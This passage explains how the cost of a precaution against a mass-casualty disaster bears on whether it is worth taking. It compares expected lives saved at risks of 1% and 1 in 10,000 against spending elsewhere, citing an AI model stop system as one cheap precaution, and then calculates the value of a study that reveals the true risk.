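The cost of a precaution can also determine whether it is worth taking. Suppose a precaution would halve the chance of a disaster that kills a million people. It would save 5,000 lives on average if the risk is 1%, and 50 if the risk is 1 in 10,000. The table compares these figures with the number of lives the same money could save elsewhere.

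| Lives that the money could save elsewhere | Best choice if the risk is 1% | Best choice if the risk is 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Take the precaution | Take the precaution |
| 1,000 | Take the precaution | Spend the money elsewhere |
| 10,000 | Spend the money elsewhere | Spend the money elsewhere |

The regulator needs to distinguish the two risks only if the money spent on a precaution could save between 50 and 5,000 lives elsewhere. Many basic precautions probably cost far less than it would take to save 50 lives elsewhere. For example, OpenAI built a central system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. If a disaster could kill a million people, such a system would be worth having whether the risk was 1% or 1 in 10,000.

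When the decision does depend on the risk, the regulator can work out how much it would be worth to learn more. Suppose a government must choose between removing a hazard and saving 1,000 lives through roads and hospitals, and thinks the true risk is equally likely to be 1% or 1 in 10,000. Removing the hazard would save 10,000 lives if the risk is 1% and 100 if it is 1 in 10,000. The average is 5,050, so without further evidence the government should remove the hazard. If a perfect study could reveal the true risk first, the government would remove the hazard only if the risk was 1%, and would otherwise choose roads and hospitals. That would save 5,500 lives on average, so the study would be worth 450 lives. It would be worth less if the hazard might strike before the study was finished.
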